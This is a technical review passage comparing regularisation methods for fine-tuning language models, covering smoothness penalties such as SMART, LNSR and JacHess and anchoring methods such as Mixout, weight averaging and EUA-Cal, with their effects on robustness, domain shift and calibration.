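**Virtual adversarial training** adds the KL divergence KL(p(x), p(x + r)) to the loss, where p(x) is the predicted probabilities and r is the change of a fixed small length that increases the divergence most. To find r, the method starts from a random direction, computes the direction in which the divergence rises fastest, and rescales it to the fixed length. The added term uses no labels, so the method also works on unlabelled text.

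**SMART** minimises L(θ) + λR(θ), where L is the ordinary loss for weights θ. For classification, R is the average over the training examples of

max [KL(p(x), p(x′)) + KL(p(x′), p(x))],

with the maximum taken over all x′ within a small distance of x. A second component of SMART stops each update from changing the model's predictions too abruptly. *SMART* (2019) reports better results on GLUE, SNLI and ANLI with models such as BERT and RoBERTa. The gains don't appear everywhere, though. *BERTer* (2024) applied the smoothness term to three tasks and found that it improved accuracy only on paraphrase detection.

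**R3F** keeps SMART's two-way divergence but replaces the search with a random change, which saves most of the computation.

**FreeLB** trains the model to give the correct label even after the worst small change:

max over small δ of −log p(correct label | x + δ).

FreeLB takes several steps towards a higher loss and collects the weight gradients from those steps to train the model. The target is still 100% for the correct label, so this training encourages high confidence over a whole neighbourhood of each example.

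**LNSR**, or layer-wise noise stability regularisation, acts inside the network. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, first injected noise into a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and followed it upwards. The disturbance shrank in the lower layers but became erratic in the higher ones, and models in which it stayed small tended to be more accurate. Their penalty is

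Σᵣ λᵣ ‖fᵣ(x + ε) − fᵣ(x)‖²,

where fᵣ is the output of layer r and ε is random noise about 5% as large as the embedding.

Most random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions lead away from anything real text produces. A second version of LNSR, called in-manifold, therefore builds its noise from the differences between a token's embedding and those of its 10 nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.

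### What LNSR did under domain shift

Hua and colleagues compared the methods on small GLUE tasks, with 25 random starts each. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large averaged 70.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71.9% with FreeLB, 72.2% with SMART, and 73.3% and 74.3% with the two versions of LNSR. With RoBERTa-large, LNSR had no advantage over FreeLB. In-manifold LNSR and FreeLB both reached 82.9%, standard LNSR reached 81.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.0%.

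They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SQuAD and tested it on six other question-answering sets from MRQA. The scores are F1 for the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, averaged over five runs:

| Test set | Ordinary | SMART | Standard LNSR | In-manifold LNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (original) | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| DROP (Wikipedia) | 57.6 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 61.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
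| RE (Wikipedia) | 88.0 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| RACE (exams) | 52.5 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| TextbookQA | 51.9 | 54.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 65.6 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| Average of the six shifted sets | 62.9 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 63.7 |

Both versions of LNSR beat ordinary fine-tuning on every shifted set, but by less than a point on average. The averages for SMART and LNSR are too close to tell apart, and SMART was ahead on the exam and textbook questions. The drop of about 31 points between SQuAD and the other sets hardly changed. Making the model smoother near its training examples evidently does little to improve its performance on questions far from them.

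### Is it enough to train on noisy inputs?

A simpler approach adds noise to the training inputs and keeps the ordinary loss. For a single output and squared error, averaging over noise with variance σ² adds roughly

σ² [‖J‖² + (f(x) − y) × (the sum of the Hessian's diagonal)]

to the loss on the clean input. This link to older penalties on derivatives, known as Tikhonov regularisation, is a classic result that Hua and colleagues restate. The first term rewards flatness. The second can be negative, and then it rewards curvature.

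LNSR compares the noisy output with the clean output rather than with the label, which removes the unwanted term. To first order, noise ε changes output i by Σⱼ Jᵢⱼεⱼ, where J is the Jacobian. The entries of ε are independent with mean zero and variance σ², so when this sum is squared, the cross terms average to zero, leaving σ² Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ². Summing this over all outputs gives σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of J.

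When Hua and colleagues added plain random noise to BERT-large without a penalty, accuracy on RTE rose by only 0.5 points, about as much as from one more pass over the data. The score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, fell from 60.5 to 60.2, while standard LNSR raised it to 63.4. The kind of noise also matters. In-manifold noise without a penalty raised RTE accuracy from 70.1% to 73.1%, which was most of the full method's gain.

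Noise in the text itself has even less effect on clean accuracy. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), published in April, corrupted part of the fine-tuning data for three decoder-only models. It changed single characters in about 10% of the words of an input, introduced grammatical errors, or replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and F1 for question answering, with noise levels of 20%, 30% and 40%:

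| Model and task | Clean training data | Typos | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B, sentiment | 94.4 | 94.2 / 94.0 / 94.2 | 90.7 / 81.6 / 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 94.1 | 94.0 / 94.4 / 94.1 | 91.6 / 95.1 / 85.1 |
| Qwen2 0.5B, questions | 68.0 | 70.0 / 69.6 / 69.6 | 60.9 / 51.9 / 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, questions | 85.7 | 86.9 / 86.1 / 83.7 | 79.0 / 52.2 / 73.9 |

Wrong answers in the training data did far more damage than typos, which sometimes came with slightly higher scores. The study suggests that typos made the models more robust, but it tested them only on clean text and did not measure calibration. The results also seem to vary by chance. Llama 2 did better with 40% wrong answers than with 30%, so gains of a point or two from typos are weak evidence of a benefit. The safest conclusion is that a developer need not remove every misspelling.

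### Estimating a Jacobian without computing it

Hutchinson's estimator uses random projections to estimate a Jacobian penalty without computing the full Jacobian. For a layer of Llama 2, computing the full Jacobian would take a separate backward pass for each of the 4,096 outputs per token.

Draw a vector v with one entry per output, each from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Multiplying it by the Jacobian gives a vector whose entry j is Σᵢ vᵢJᵢⱼ. The average of vᵢ² is 1, and the average of vᵢvₖ is 0 when i and k differ. Squaring the entry and averaging over v therefore leaves Σᵢ Jᵢⱼ², and summing over j gives

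average of ‖vᵀJ‖² = Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = ‖J‖²_F.

The vector vᵀJ is the gradient of a single number, the sum of the outputs weighted by v, so one backward pass computes it. The Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a squared Frobenius norm of 10. The estimate ‖vᵀJ‖² is 10.53 for a draw of v = (1.2, 0.3) and 2.25 for v = (0.5, −1). Single estimates are noisy, but their average approaches 10 over many draws, and training makes thousands of draws.

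A preprint by Jukić and Šnajder describes v as a vector of length 1. Using such a vector would divide the average by the number of outputs.

The same trick works for the Hessian of one output: replace the outputs in the weighted sum with that output's slopes, and differentiate again.

### How JacHess works

JacHess, the method that Jukić and Šnajder introduced in 2024, penalises both matrices throughout the network. Earlier methods from image research looked only at the last step. Jacobian regularisation penalises the slopes of the logits with respect to the input, and Cross-Hölder regularisation adds their curvature. JacHess treats each block of the network as a layer and adds up

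Σₖ λₖ (‖J⁽ᵏ⁾‖_F + Σ_d ‖H_d⁽ᵏ⁾‖_F),

where J⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Jacobian of layer k's output with respect to the embeddings, and H_d⁽ᵏ⁾ is the Hessian of output dimension d.

A layer has too many dimensions to estimate a Hessian for each, so JacHess samples a few at random, usually 10. In Jukić's tests, Llama 2 had an average GLUE score of 87.3 with no Hessians, 89.5 with 10 and 88.0 with 50. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 86.8, so the Jacobian part alone added only 0.5 points. Jukić attributes the decline at 50 to excessive smoothing.

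The layer weights λₖ depend on the pretrained model. Before fine-tuning, JacHess measures each layer's Jacobian norm jₖ and sets

λ = ξ × softmax(−j),

with ξ equal to the learning rate. If three layers had norms of 1, 2 and 3, they would receive 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the total weight. The smoothest layer gets the strongest penalty, which may seem backwards, because the roughest layer has the most room to improve. But when Jukić reversed the weights, Llama 2's score dropped to 81.9, well below ordinary fine-tuning. Equal weights gave 88.3. Jukić and Šnajder's explanation is that fine-tuning works best when it preserves the pattern of smoothness from pretraining.

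JacHess has two versions: one adds the penalty to the loss on the training examples, and the other alternates between ordinary training on labelled examples and minimising the penalty alone on 1,000 unlabelled ones. The second version did better for all five models in the study. Because it uses extra data, a fair comparison is with continued pretraining on unlabelled text before fine-tuning, a standard way to use such data. That raised Llama 2's average from 86.8 to 87.5. JacHess reached 89.5 with unlabelled examples but 87.6 without them, so a developer who has none should expect the smaller gain.

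### Results on corrupted text

Jukić's 2025 thesis tested the models on GLUE after replacing up to 20% of the tokens with a placeholder for unknown words. The table compares average scores on clean text and at the highest level of corruption, with the drop in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary | JacHess, training data only | JacHess, with unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 → 67.1 (8.1) | 76.5 → 70.2 (6.3) | 78.3 → 72.9 (5.4) |
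| OPT, 125M | 69.4 → 61.3 (8.1) | 72.4 → 68.9 (3.5) | 73.9 → 70.4 (3.5) |
| OPT, 6.7B | 84.4 → 78.7 (5.7) | 85.2 → 80.4 (4.8) | 87.0 → 81.3 (5.7) |
| Llama 2, 7B | 86.8 → 78.6 (8.2) | 87.6 → 80.8 (6.8) | 89.5 → 82.9 (6.6) |

Llama 2 fine-tuned with JacHess and unlabelled text scored 82.9 on the corrupted inputs, compared with 78.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. But it was also 2.7 points ahead on clean text, so only 1.6 of the 4.3 points come from better resistance to noise. For the larger OPT model, corruption lowered the score by the same amount with and without JacHess. JacHess protected the small models much more clearly.

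When Jukić and Šnajder added random noise to the embeddings instead, JacHess kept its accuracy better than ordinary fine-tuning as the noise grew. Cross-Hölder regularisation made no clear difference, although it too penalises sensitivity to the embeddings. They suspect JacHess did better because it penalises every layer, not just the logits.

### Results under domain shift

For the shift tests, Jukić paired datasets with similar tasks. The training sets had at most 10,000 examples. These are the scores for Llama 2, with JacHess in the version that uses unlabelled text. The last column shows how much JacHess gained on the same test task when the model had trained on that task's own data:

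| Training → test | Ordinary | Cross-Hölder | JacHess | Gain under shift | Gain without shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 91.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 82.4 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 1.4 | – |
| RTE → QNLI | 76.8 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| QNLI → RTE | 83.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| MRPC → QQP | 74.1 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| QQP → MRPC | 79.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

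MRPC, like QQP, asks whether two texts mean the same. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

JacHess beat ordinary fine-tuning on every pair with both Llama 2 and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT. Cross-Hölder regularisation had the best result for the shift from SST-2 to IMDb with both models. Over the five pairs that allow the comparison, Llama 2 gained an average of 3.8 points under shift and 2.4 points without it. Much of the benefit is therefore a general improvement in accuracy, with some added resistance to the shift.

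The largest gain, 7 points from QQP to MRPC, may come partly from the model labelling more pairs as paraphrases. The study reports F1 for MRPC elsewhere, and about two thirds of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, so labelling every pair a paraphrase would give an F1 of about 81. If this result is also an F1 score, that is higher than ordinary fine-tuning achieved.

Jukić and Šnajder state that the unlabelled examples came only from the dataset used for training, so the models did not see the new domain in advance, as they would in domain adaptation. However, they report no shift results for the version without unlabelled text, which may well gain less.

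### Computing cost and guarantees

JacHess takes a lot of compute per example because training has to differentiate through derivatives. With as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones, fine-tuning Llama 2 with it took 3.2 times as long. With 1,000 unlabelled and 10,000 labelled examples, the factor falls to about 1.22. The saving is smaller on small tasks such as RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples and where the same calculation gives a factor of 1.9.

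LNSR needs only a second run of the model on the noisy input. Methods that search for the worst change need at least one further backward pass to find it, and FreeLB needs several. Hua and colleagues estimate that generating in-manifold noise takes about as much compute as an adversarial search, so LNSR saves compute over these methods only when it uses plain random noise.

These penalties lower sensitivity only at the points seen in training, so none of them guarantees a small Lipschitz constant. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), controlling the constant in Transformers is still an open problem. One recent attempt it describes, JaSMin, penalises the Jacobian of the attention softmax, which determines how much each token draws on the others. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) instead proposes lightweight tuning with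 testable certificates of robustness. It argues that LoRA fine-tuning needs correct labels and offers no such certificate, even when it makes a model more robust.

### Must a smoother model be better calibrated?

Jukić argues that smoothness makes a model robust, and that robustness in turn improves calibration. The results on clean text fit this account. They are averages over six two-label GLUE tasks, with eight bins for ECE and unlabelled text for both regularisers:

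| Model | ECE: ordinary | ECE: Cross-Hölder | ECE: JacHess | Brier: ordinary → JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.213 → 0.184 |
| OPT, 125M | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.256 → 0.204 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.184 → 0.157 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.189 → 0.094 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.167 → 0.089 |

JacHess halved Llama 2's ECE. For BERT the improvement was only 0.7 points, which is small enough to be chance.

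The fall in the Brier score is too large for calibration alone to explain. The calibration part of a top-label Brier score can't exceed ECE times the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Even with a gap of 20 points, that limit is less than 0.01 for Llama 2, or 0.02 if the score sums over both labels. The Brier score fell by 0.078, so most of the improvement must come from more accurate answers and from confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

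These are the only calibration results for JacHess, and all come from clean test data that resembles the training data. Jukić measured accuracy but not calibration on the corrupted and shifted inputs. The baseline ECE was also only 3.4 points, far below the 17 to 31 points that other researchers measured after fine-tuning Llama models on small sets of science questions. JacHess therefore remains untested on badly overconfident models. The study also doesn't compare it with temperature scaling.

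In theory, a model can be perfectly smooth and still badly calibrated. For example, a classifier that answers "positive" with 99% confidence for every text has a Jacobian and Hessian of zero everywhere, but it is badly overconfident if many of the texts are negative.

It matters, too, what a method penalises. Suppose that a two-label model's logits differ by 2 and that a small change to the input reduces this difference by 10%. Training then inflates all the logits by a factor of 2 or 4:

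| Difference between logits | Confidence | Squared change in the difference | Two-way KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.04 | 0.0045 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.16 | 0.0034 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.64 | 0.0003 |

A penalty on changes in the logits discourages overconfidence because it grows as the logits inflate, whereas a penalty on changes in the probabilities shrinks because the softmax flattens out near 100%. With two labels, the spectral norm of the softmax's Jacobian is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at 50% confidence and 0.02 at 99%. Virtual adversarial training, SMART and R3F all compare probabilities, so a model that is already confident can reduce their penalties by becoming more confident.

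This may be why virtual adversarial training barely improved BERT's calibration in Kong and colleagues' comparison. These methods may still help in some cases, because they penalise an example near the boundary between two labels if a small change can flip its answer, and the penalty grows with logit inflation.

Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *ROAST*, provide the broadest test of calibration for this family. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and on MNLI, three times per method, and averaged ECE over original, shifted and adversarial test sets:

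| Method | SST-2: shifted accuracy (%) | SST-2: adversarial accuracy (%) | SST-2: ECE | MNLI: shifted accuracy (%) | MNLI: adversarial accuracy (%) | MNLI: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8 | 66.3 | 7.1 | 64.3 | 48.6 | 12.6 |
| Dropped words | 90.0 | 69.5 | 7.3 | 63.2 | 52.5 | 12.2 |
| Adversarial embeddings | 91.8 | 69.9 | 5.5 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 12.5 |
| FreeLB | 91.9 | 70.1 | 6.5 | 64.9 | 49.5 | 12.3 |
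| SMART | 91.5 | 70.1 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 11.4 |
| R3F | 91.8 | 69.1 | 5.8 | 63.5 | 50.3 | 11.4 |

"Dropped words" means deleting random words from the training text, and "adversarial embeddings" means training on the worst small change to the embeddings.

The four embedding methods lowered ECE on SST-2 by 0.6 to 1.6 points. On MNLI the reductions were at most 1.3 points, and several were no larger than the variation between runs. Deleting words had no clear effect on ECE on either task and reduced accuracy on the shifted sets.

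Accuracy on adversarial inputs improved more consistently, but the test favours every alternative to ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues created some of the adversarial examples by attacking ordinarily fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models. A model trained another way may get some of these examples right just because it makes different mistakes, which would explain why even deleting random words appeared to help. The average ECE includes these examples, so any such advantage would also make the alternatives look better calibrated.

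## Does staying close to the pretrained or early model help?

Smoothness penalties limit how much a model's output changes when its input changes. Other regularisers limit how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state, or from a checkpoint (a saved copy) early in fine-tuning. The idea is that pretraining on varied text produces general features and sensible confidence, which fine-tuning on a narrow dataset overwrites. Keeping the model close to its earlier state should then preserve both robustness and calibration.

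These methods usually lower ECE, especially under domain shift. They reduce accuracy by between 0 and about 4 points, and the loss tends to be smaller for methods that constrain the model's predictions instead of its weights.

### What does fine-tuning overwrite?

He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, first checked whether a pretrained model is well calibrated before fine-tuning. They had RoBERTa-base predict hidden tokens, its pretraining task, in text from seven datasets. With 15% of the tokens hidden, as in pretraining, ECE was between 2.7 and 7.5 points. Hiding half the tokens, which amounts to heavy input noise, raised it only to between 4.3 and 10.1 points.

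They then fine-tuned the model on Quora question pairs and gave it Wikipedia passages, for which neither label makes sense. Throughout training, its average confidence on these passages was higher than on the Quora questions or on tweets, and it approached 100% after three epochs.

This is only suggestive, because good calibration at filling in words doesn't guarantee good calibration at classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how the damage could occur. Suppose the correct output for inputs a and b is 2(a + b), and pretraining has already found the right feature, a + b, so the head only has to learn to multiply it by 2. But b is zero in every training example.

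Linear probing, which trains the head and freezes everything else, learns the factor 2 and is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning changes the head and the feature together. If the head starts at 1, small training steps raise both the head and the feature's weight on a to about 1.41, which fits the training data because 1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2. The weight on b stays at 1 because b is always zero in the training data and so produces no gradient. For an input with a = 0 and b = 1, the model outputs 1.41 instead of 2.

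In ten tests with image models, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on the original data and 59% on shifted data, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on the original data and 10 points on the shifted data. These advantages depend on good pretrained features and a large shift. When the features were weaker or the shift was small, full fine-tuning could beat linear probing on shifted data too.

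Preserving features does not always improve calibration. Tomihari and Sato (2024) tested head-first training on RoBERTa-base in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. On the small RTE dataset, ECE was 21.7 points with head-first training and 21.2 without it. With LoRA, head-first training more than halved the distance that the features moved, yet ECE rose from 11.9 to 18.1, probably because the head's weights grew about 25 times as large as with LoRA alone, which inflates the logits. Temperature scaling reduced ECE to between 5 and 6.2 points for all four models.

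### Holding back the weights

The most direct method penalises the distance between the current weights w and the pretrained weights w₀:

cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖².

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead of their pretrained values w₀, so it moves the model away from what it learned in pretraining. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that pulling towards w₀ was much more effective in image networks, and that it still helped when combined with early stopping. This penalty can't apply to a new classification head, which has no pretrained weights.

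Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, get a similar effect by randomly restoring pretrained weights during training. At each step, Mixout picks neurons with probability p and resets their outgoing weights to the pretrained values. For the remaining weights, it enlarges the deviation from the pretrained value so that the average stays the same:

w₀ with probability p, or w₀ + (w − w₀)/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p.

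For example, if a weight was 0.5 after pretraining and is now 0.6, Mixout with p = 0.9 uses 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.5 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The further a weight has moved, the more violently it jumps, so training favours solutions near the pretrained model. For a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic, Lee and colleagues prove that

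average loss with Mixout ≥ ordinary loss + [mp / (2(1 − p))] ‖w − w₀‖²,

where m is a lower limit on the curvature. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 makes this implied penalty almost four times as strong. The losses of real networks are not strongly convex, so the theorem is a guide to what Mixout does and not a guarantee.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Mixout helped mainly by reducing the number of failed training runs. With BERT-large on RTE, Mixout with p = 0.8 raised the average accuracy of 20 runs from 56.5% to 64.0%, but the best run improved only from 73.6% to 74.0%. On the much larger SST-2, Mixout combined with a weight-distance penalty made almost no difference. They did not measure calibration.

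LoRA also limits how much the model can change by freezing the pretrained weights, but the Llama 2 model described earlier was still severely overconfident.

### Continuing the pretraining task

A model can also practise its pretraining task while it learns the new one. He and colleagues add the loss for filling in hidden tokens to the classification loss:

cross-entropy + α × (loss on hidden tokens) + β‖f(x)‖,

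where f(x) is the encoder's feature vector and the last term discourages large features. The text with hidden tokens needs no labels. One version takes it from the task's own training data. The other uses Wikipedia text from the pretraining corpus and trains the model to match the original RoBERTa's probabilities for each hidden token, instead of the token itself.

They compared both with the methods that restrict the weights, using RoBERTa-base and five runs per method. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

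| Method | SNLI (original) | MNLI (shifted) | QQP (original) | TwitterPPDB (shifted) | SWAG (original) | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21 (91.9) | 4.06 (79.9) | 2.44 (91.3) | 10.09 (86.2) | 1.38 (84.0) | 8.80 (43.0) |
| LoRA | 1.28 (89.9) | 1.70 (77.5) | 1.05 (88.5) | 8.55 (85.5) | 5.12 (80.0) | 4.38 (43.2) |
| Weight-distance penalty | 1.71 (91.1) | 0.87 (78.4) | 1.25 (90.0) | 8.01 (85.3) | 1.29 (84.2) | 8.21 (42.7) |
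| Mixout | 1.70 (90.7) | 1.14 (78.8) | 1.17 (89.8) | 5.75 (83.7) | 0.78 (83.2) | 7.52 (45.2) |
| Hidden tokens, task text | 0.67 (92.0) | 1.26 (79.9) | 0.57 (90.4) | 6.49 (86.7) | 0.91 (84.5) | 7.64 (43.8) |
| Hidden tokens, Wikipedia | 1.09 (91.7) | 1.20 (79.4) | 0.91 (90.5) | 1.27 (86.5) | 1.94 (83.5) | 5.23 (44.8) |

Every method lowered ECE on all three shifted sets. The improvements on MNLI are about what temperature scaling achieved for the same model in Desai and Durrett's tests. The improvements on tweets and HellaSWAG are more interesting, because temperature scaling had left ECE there at 7.9 and 11.2 points. Adding label smoothing to the Wikipedia version lowered ECE on HellaSWAG to 1.62 points.

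On SWAG and HellaSWAG, LoRA's results look like those of label smoothing. ECE rose on SWAG but fell on HellaSWAG, as it would if LoRA had simply made the model less confident on both.

The fall to 1.27 on tweets came partly from the Wikipedia text and partly from matching the original model. With Wikipedia text but ordinary hidden-token training, ECE was 2.86. On HellaSWAG, the choice of text made no difference without matching the original model. He and colleagues also tuned their method's settings on validation data from both the original and the shifted domains, which a developer facing an unknown domain could not do. The reported improvement under shift is therefore probably optimistic.

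Also training on the pretraining task took 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and Mixout took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long. The weight-distance penalty added no measurable time.

### Averaging the weights afterwards

Weight averaging lets the model train freely and then moves it part of the way back. *EpiCaR* (2026) gives the simplest version:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_pretrained + λθ_tuned.

For a model trained with LoRA, this just multiplies the correction BA by λ. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method to make image models more robust. It improved accuracy under shift by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods without lowering accuracy on the original data.

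In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) applied averaging to instruction-tuned language models, which were severely overconfident before averaging. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an ECE of 2 points after pretraining and 53 after its developers instruction-tuned it, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%.

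For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, some mixtures were better than the tuned model in both respects:

| Test set | Pretrained: accuracy (%) | Tuned: accuracy (%) | Tuned: ECE | Mixture: accuracy (%) | Mixture: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning tasks), λ = 0.9 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 19.8 | 51.0 | 7.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), λ = 0.7 | 31.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 6.5 |

The reductions in ECE are far too large to be due to chance. The gains in accuracy are less certain, since these are favourable points from a series of mixtures and GPQA has only a few hundred questions. Averaging also loses some of the benefits of tuning, as the models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text as λ fell. These experiments don't test how much averaging helps a language model fine-tuned for a single task.

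### Using an early model as an anchor

Constraining weights is an indirect way to control confidence, because a small change in the weights can sometimes change the probabilities a lot. For decoder-only models, a common alternative compares the probabilities themselves. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) writes the loss as

cross-entropy + β × KL(p(x), p₀(x)),

where p(x) and p₀(x) are the next-token probabilities of the current model and of a frozen reference model.

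EUA-Cal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, uses a similar penalty but takes an early checkpoint as the reference. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model with cross-entropy, then use validation data to pick an early checkpoint with good calibration and reasonable accuracy. Freeze it as the anchor.
2. Record the anchor's probabilities pᵗ and feature vector for every training example.
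3. For each label, average the feature vectors of its examples, after scaling them to length 1. Examples count for more if the anchor gives their correct label a higher probability. The result is the label's prototype.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each example's features and every prototype, divide by a constant τ, and apply a softmax. This gives a second set of probabilities, q, which is more spread out for examples that lie between prototypes.
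5. Run the full training with the loss

   cross-entropy + α KL(pᵗ, p) + β KL(q, p).

The order of the distributions in the KL terms matters. Suppose the anchor gives two labels 70% and 30%, and the current model gives them 99.9% and 0.1%. KL(pᵗ, p) is 1.46 and grows without limit as the model's confidence approaches 100%. With the order reversed, the penalty is 0.35 and stays below 0.36, so it does much less to prevent extreme confidence.

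EUA-Cal amounts to label smoothing with a different amount for each example. If y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, the loss on one example is lowest at

p = (y + αpᵗ + βq) / (1 + α + β).

Xie and colleagues recommend values of α and β between 0.1 and 0.3. With both at 0.2, if the anchor gives the correct label a probability of 99% and the prototypes give it 95%, the target for that label is 99%. If both give it 40%, the target is 83%. Ordinary label smoothing would use the same target in both cases.

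For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they tested each part separately. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

| Version | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.24 (81.3) | 6.54 (92.8) | 6.42 (93.4) |
| Prediction term only | 7.47 (81.1) | 2.67 (91.3) | 4.21 (93.3) |
| Prototype term only | 7.79 (81.1) | 4.67 (91.3) | 2.44 (93.1) |
| Both terms, late anchor | 9.71 (80.1) | 6.64 (92.9) | 5.11 (94.3) |
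| Both terms, early anchor | 3.60 (80.9) | 1.67 (92.7) | 2.19 (93.9) |

The late anchor was a checkpoint with higher validation accuracy but worse calibration. On ARC-Easy it did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, which supports the claim that the anchor's calibration matters.

Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the two terms contribute different information is less certain, because adding the second term also makes the targets softer. With each term weighted at 0.2, the training label makes up 83% of the target with one term and 71% with two. A single term with a larger weight might achieve much of the same improvement.

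The best anchor for both ARC sets was the pretrained Llama 3. On these tasks, EUA-Cal therefore preserves the confidence from pretraining, as He and colleagues' hypothesis would suggest, rather than something the model learned early in fine-tuning.

### Would early stopping be enough?

If the early model is well calibrated, a developer could simply stop there. Xie and colleagues do not include an early-stopped model among their baselines, but they report an early and a late checkpoint on SciQ:

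| Model | Early: accuracy (%) | Early: ECE | Late: accuracy (%) | Late: ECE | EUA-Cal: accuracy (%) | EUA-Cal: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 93.0 | 2.82 | 93.4 | 6.33 | 93.9 | 2.19 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 95.3 | 2.37 | 96.7 | 3.14 | 96.8 | 1.55 |

For Llama 3, stopping early would have achieved most of the improvement in ECE. The remaining difference of 0.6 points is too small to mean much on 1,000 test questions, and accuracy differs by nine questions. For Qwen3, stopping early would have reduced accuracy more. On ARC-Challenge, where the best anchor was the pretrained model, the equivalent of early stopping might be not to fine-tune.

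*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) explains that the calibration and refinement parts of the loss usually reach their minima at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. It recommends choosing the checkpoint with the best refinement and correcting its calibration afterwards, for example with temperature scaling. This is a strong, low-compute alternative to EUA-Cal when the test data resemble the training data, but Xie and colleagues don't compare the two.

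Early stopping seems to help less under domain shift. In the image experiments of Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, full fine-tuning did not match linear probing on strongly shifted data at any point in training, provided the pretrained features were good. The classifier trained by He and colleagues was more confident on Wikipedia passages than on real question pairs from the start of training, so stopping sooner would not have fixed the problem.

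### How much accuracy does holding back cost?

Restricting how much a model's weights can change may stop it from learning a new task well, and the results partly support this concern. In He and colleagues' comparison, LoRA lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy on the original test sets, and Mixout lost 2.5 points on tweets. They note that restricting the weights improved calibration only when the restriction was strong throughout training. LoRA's loss may be partly due to its default settings, since it matched full fine-tuning on GLUE in the comparison described earlier.

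Methods that constrain predictions did better. Practising on Wikipedia text lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on every original test set and raised it on two of the three shifted ones. EUA-Cal changed Llama 3's accuracy by at most half a point on the three original test sets, but reduced it more under shift. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 77.6% with EUA-Cal and 79.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. A later section compares EUA-Cal's calibration under shift with that of other methods.

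These tasks may make the approach look better than it is, because the pretrained models could already do much of what they required. Llama 3 gained only 0.4 points on SciQ between the early and late checkpoints, so a regulariser had little learning to restrict. Tasks that require more new learning are a harder test. When *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 to write code, LoRA with a rank of 16 preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning but learned less about coding.

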